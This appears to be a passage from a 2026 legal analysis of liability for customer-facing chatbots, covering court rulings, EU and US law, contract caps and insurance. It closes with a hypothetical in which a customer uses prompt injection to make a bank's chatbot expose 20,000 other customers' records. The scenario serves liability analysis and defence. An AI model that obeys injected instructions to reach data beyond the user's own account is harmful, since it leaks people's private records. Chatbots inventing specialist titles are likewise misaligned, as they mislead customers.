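In 2026 a higher German court reached a similar result in a case involving Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. In April 2025 the company's AI chatbot answered three questions by describing the doctors as medical specialists. They were not, and two of the three specialist titles it used do not exist.

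The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer group that sued. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it using only accurate texts, and that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges rejected all three arguments. They found that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, because it had quickly added a prompt instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist" after the complaint. They also held Aesthetify responsible for the contractor's failings, and they thought many consumers trust a machine's answers more than a person's.

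A deployer in Germany will therefore struggle to avoid liability to customers by blaming its vendor. It may still be able to recover its losses from the vendor, but the court did not have to consider that. The judges also left open whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions, which is close to the question a prompt injection case would raise.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies strictly liable (that is, without having to be at fault) for what their chatbots say. The two cases only partly support this. The Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The German court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, a remedy that does not depend on fault, and to pay €260 towards the cost of a warning letter. Neither case shows that a careful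 company would have to pay damages. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the German ruling was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal.

A Munich case came closer to testing a model provider's liability. The court temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries in its search results (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). Google had argued that users could check the claims for themselves. The court answered that the summaries were above all an expression of Google's own business, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), which welcomes the decision. But Google both trained the model and published the summaries. A company that only rents its model to a bank's vendor could argue that the bank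 is the publisher. Google said that this ruling, too, was not final, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*.

### Has a court held a vendor liable?

No court appears to have ordered a platform vendor to compensate a deployer's customers for harm caused by a manipulated chatbot. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had not found even an American equivalent of the Air Canada case.

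American vendors face privacy claims. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon accused Google of eavesdropping because its customer-service AI processed their calls. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an outsider to the calls if it was able to use them for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. This was an early ruling, and the case did not involve a breach. Still, a bank has reason to check whether its contract lets the vendor train models on customers' conversations.

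### What the EU's AI Act requires of each company

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts its own name on it. For a typical customer-facing chatbot, that is the platform vendor. The bank is the "deployer", although a bank that has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name can also count as the provider. Companies such as OpenAI are providers of "general-purpose AI models" and have separate duties.

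The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the Act's deadlines in July. The table gives the dates now in force.

| Company | Main duties for a customer-facing chatbot | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot provider, usually the vendor | Design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Chatbot provider, usually the vendor | Mark generated text so that software can recognise it | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for chatbots already on the market |
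| Provider and deployer | Support their staff's understanding of AI | February 2, 2025, in a stricter form that the July law softened |
| Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight; the provider must also ensure suitable cybersecurity | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| General-purpose model provider | Document the model for companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also test against attacks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 |

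A chatbot that answers questions about fees is normally not high-risk, so the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems will not cover it even after 2027. A chatbot that assesses whether a customer can have a loan is probably high-risk. Most of these duties will not apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

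The postponement did not affect the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to the law firm COBALT and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. White & Case adds that the July law gave the European Commission's AI Office direct supervision of certain AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. An assistant like Meta's, offered to Instagram users in Europe, would probably come under the Office's supervision on both grounds.

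Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, which for most duties is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not entitle customers to compensation, so they have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make compensation claims easier but withdrew it in early 2025, as Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* notes.

### Leaked records under data-protection law

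The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the strongest claim if her records leak. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is normally the controller, and the platform vendor is its processor. The model provider is usually a second processor working for the vendor, but if it uses the conversations for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

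Both kinds of company must keep the data secure. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also warn customers if the risk to them is high. The Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches. That proposal was still under negotiation in late July 2026.

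Under the GDPR, a customer can claim compensation for financial loss and distress. She can sue the bank for violating the regulation, and the vendor if it broke a processor's duties or ignored the bank's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, she can collect the full amount from either. The one that pays can then recover the other's share.

The bank cannot avoid liability just because a criminal took the data. In a December 2023 case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, and that a person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. But a breach does not in itself prove that the security was inadequate, so a bank with good records of its tests and permissions has a real defence.

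Compensation is usually small. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough for a simple loss of control over personal data. Regulators can demand far more, including from vendors. In March 2025 the British data-protection regulator issued its first fine to a data processor, charging Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack.

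### Product liability from December 9, 2026

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, even without proof of carelessness. It treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The directive can also cover an older chatbot if the manufacturer later makes substantial changes to it.

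Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a bank cannot use it to recover its own business losses. Individuals can claim only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the destruction or corruption of personal data. A patient could claim if a defective clinic chatbot caused her physical harm, and a customer whose vendor deleted her family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, which are the two most likely results of an attack on a bank's chatbot.

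Where the directive does apply, the injured person can sue the maker of the chatbot and the maker of a defective component, which could include the model. Either may have to pay the full amount. An attacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, and no contract can limit what the injured person receives. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

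It is less clear how the directive treats bad advice. The directive states that information is not a product, and in 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. A patient injured by following a chatbot's dangerous advice would argue that faulty software had caused the injury. The manufacturer would reply that the cause was information, which is not a product.

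Countries have to put the directive into effect through national law. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

The table sets out the main European claims.

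| Who claims | For what | Against whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Money lost by relying on a false answer | Deployer | She must have relied on it reasonably |
| Customer | Leaked personal data | Deployer, and the vendor if it broke its own duties | She must show some damage, though it can be distress |
| Customer | Injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data | Maker of the chatbot or of a defective component | Financial loss alone does not count |
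| Deployer | Its own losses | Vendor | The contract's liability cap |
| Deployer | Compensation it has paid to customers | Vendor, for the vendor's share | It has to show the vendor's share of responsibility |

A deployer that buys its chatbot from a vendor usually has no contract with the model provider, so it has few ways to sue the provider directly.

### What a customer can claim in the United States

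The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but every state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The organisation that owns the data normally has to send the notices, and a vendor holding the data for it has to alert the owner. Since January 2026, California has generally given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents.

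These laws usually list the data that triggers a notice, such as a name together with a Social Security number. In some states, a chatbot could therefore give a thief useful information, such as whom a customer pays and where she shops, without triggering a notice.

Most notification laws do not entitle victims to compensation. California's privacy law lets a customer claim between $107 and $799 per incident, without proving financial loss, if a company's failure to use reasonable security led to the theft or disclosure of certain data. Elsewhere, victims usually rely on negligence or contract claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people suing for damages in federal court must show concrete harm, which may be difficult for someone whose data has leaked but not yet been misused.

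Consumer-protection law covers false statements. The law firm Revision Legal argues that customers who reasonably rely on a chatbot's statements can bring claims under this law against the business that deployed the chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against vendors that mislead the businesses deploying their chatbots. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, over its claims about how much those businesses would earn and its promises of refunds.

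California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it can cover a model provider, a vendor and a deployer. But it does not create a new right to sue. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else shared the fault. If a thief persuaded a bank's chatbot to change a customer's phone number, the bank could not argue that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could still blame the thief or argue that its vendor had hidden a flaw.

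### How contracts move the loss

Contracts between the companies determine who bears much of the final cost. The most important term is usually the liability cap. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Vendors often use the same formula. Larger customers can sometimes negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, known as a super-cap.

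A cap based on fees has little to do with how much harm the chatbot could cause. A shop that pays $50 a month for a chatbot plugin could recover at most $600, a year's fees, whatever the plugin leaked. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and the parties may dispute whether the cost of notifying customers counts as indirect. The law in some countries overrides a cap if the vendor was grossly negligent.

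An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from a particular kind of claim. Model providers commonly promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but that does not help a bank whose chatbot has leaked records. An indemnity can also require the deployer to protect the vendor against claims arising from the deployer's own data or settings. A bank that grants an overly broad access token might then owe its vendor money.

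Disclaimers aimed at customers are less reliable. The courts in Hamm and Munich both rejected the argument that people know to check AI answers, though the warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" did not feature in the Air Canada case. A company also cannot use its terms to remove a customer's rights under the GDPR.

A business may also be bound by its chatbot's promises. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The article argues that the business should honour the offer because it had let the chatbot appear able to make deals, which gave the chatbot "apparent authority". That argument is persuasive for an ordinary discount, but the doctrine protects only people who reasonably believe the authority exists, so a customer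 who had tricked the chatbot into the offer would have a much weaker case.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance can cover the liability that the contracts leave with the deployer, unless the policy excludes AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. General liability policies cover injuries, property damage and some other claims, such as defamation. An insurer that adopted the broadest exclusion could refuse to pay for an injury caused by a health chatbot.

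The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors. The exclusion extends to promises made by a customer-service chatbot, so a company with this exclusion could be uninsured for a case like Moffatt's.

Leaked data normally falls under cyber insurance, and these exclusions do not automatically change that. The difficulty is often how the policy defines the event. Some policies cover "unauthorised access" to a computer system, and an insurer could argue that a person who typed questions into a public chat window was authorised to do so. Specialist AI policies such as Armilla's can cover some of these losses.

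### Who pays when a bank's chatbot leaks records?

Suppose a European bank buys its chatbot from a vendor for €300,000 a year, and the vendor rents the model from a third company. A man logs in to his own account and uses prompt injection to make the chatbot look up other customers' accounts. The attack works because the vendor's software doesn't check that the requested account is his, and because the bank has issued a token that opens every account. Over three weeks, he copies the names, phone numbers and transactions of 20,000 customers.

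The bank has to notify the regulator, and also the customers because the records would help fraudsters. It spends €500,000 on investigators, €300,000 on lawyers and €200,000 on letters and a helpline. Two thousand customers claim compensation and receive €100 each, which adds €200,000. The regulator fines the bank €1 million for the excessive permissions. The total is €2.2 million, of which €1.2 million is costs and compensation.

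The customers claim against the bank because it is legally responsible to them and they know who it is. They could also sue the vendor, but few would know its name. The other 18,000 customers receive nothing, mostly because they never claim.

The bank then seeks to recover money from the vendor. Both made mistakes, and they agree that the vendor caused half of the €1.2 million, or €600,000. But the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, so the vendor pays €300,000. The bank's lawyers might argue that the cap cannot limit the bank's right under the GDPR to recover the vendor's share of the compensation. That argument depends on national law and concerns only €100,000, half of the €200,000 in compensation.

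The vendor wants to recover some of its loss from the model provider because the model followed the attacker's instructions. The provider replies that it never promised the model would resist every prompt injection and that its documentation warned developers about such attacks, and it pays nothing. Under the GDPR, the vendor is liable to the bank if the model provider breaches its data-protection duties, but here the provider kept the data it handled secure.

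The bank's cyber policy has a €250,000 deductible and does not cover fines, which many European countries do not allow companies to insure. After the vendor's payment, €900,000 of the costs remain. The insurer pays €650,000 of this if it accepts the claim, or nothing if the policy excludes AI.

| Who pays | Insurer accepts the claim | Policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | €300,000 | €300,000 |
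| Model provider | €0 | €0 |
| Bank's insurer | €650,000 | €0 |
| Bank | €1,250,000 | €1,900,000 |
| Total | €2,200,000 | €2,200,000 |

With a higher cap of at least €600,000, the vendor would have paid the bank its full half, provided it had enough money or insurance. But if the same flaw had exposed 50 banks at once, a small vendor might have gone bankrupt before paying most of them.

The result also depends on how the attacker got in. If he had stolen a properly limited token from the vendor's server, the bank would have had a stronger defence against the fine and the customers' claims, and could have blamed the vendor for the whole loss. The cap would still have limited the vendor's payment to €300,000.

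In California, the customers' claims could far exceed everything else. If all 20,000 customers were Californians and the stolen records included data protected by the state's privacy law, such as Social Security numbers, the customers could seek between $2.1 million and $16 million in a class action. The bank could not defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and the vendor's liability would still be capped at one year's fees.

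The thief may also use the records to steal from customers. European payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the thief phones a customer, mentions her real transactions and persuades her to send the money herself, she has usually authorised the payment, and her right to a refund is much weaker. She might then have to prove that the thief's information came from the chatbot, and she would need the logs to do so.
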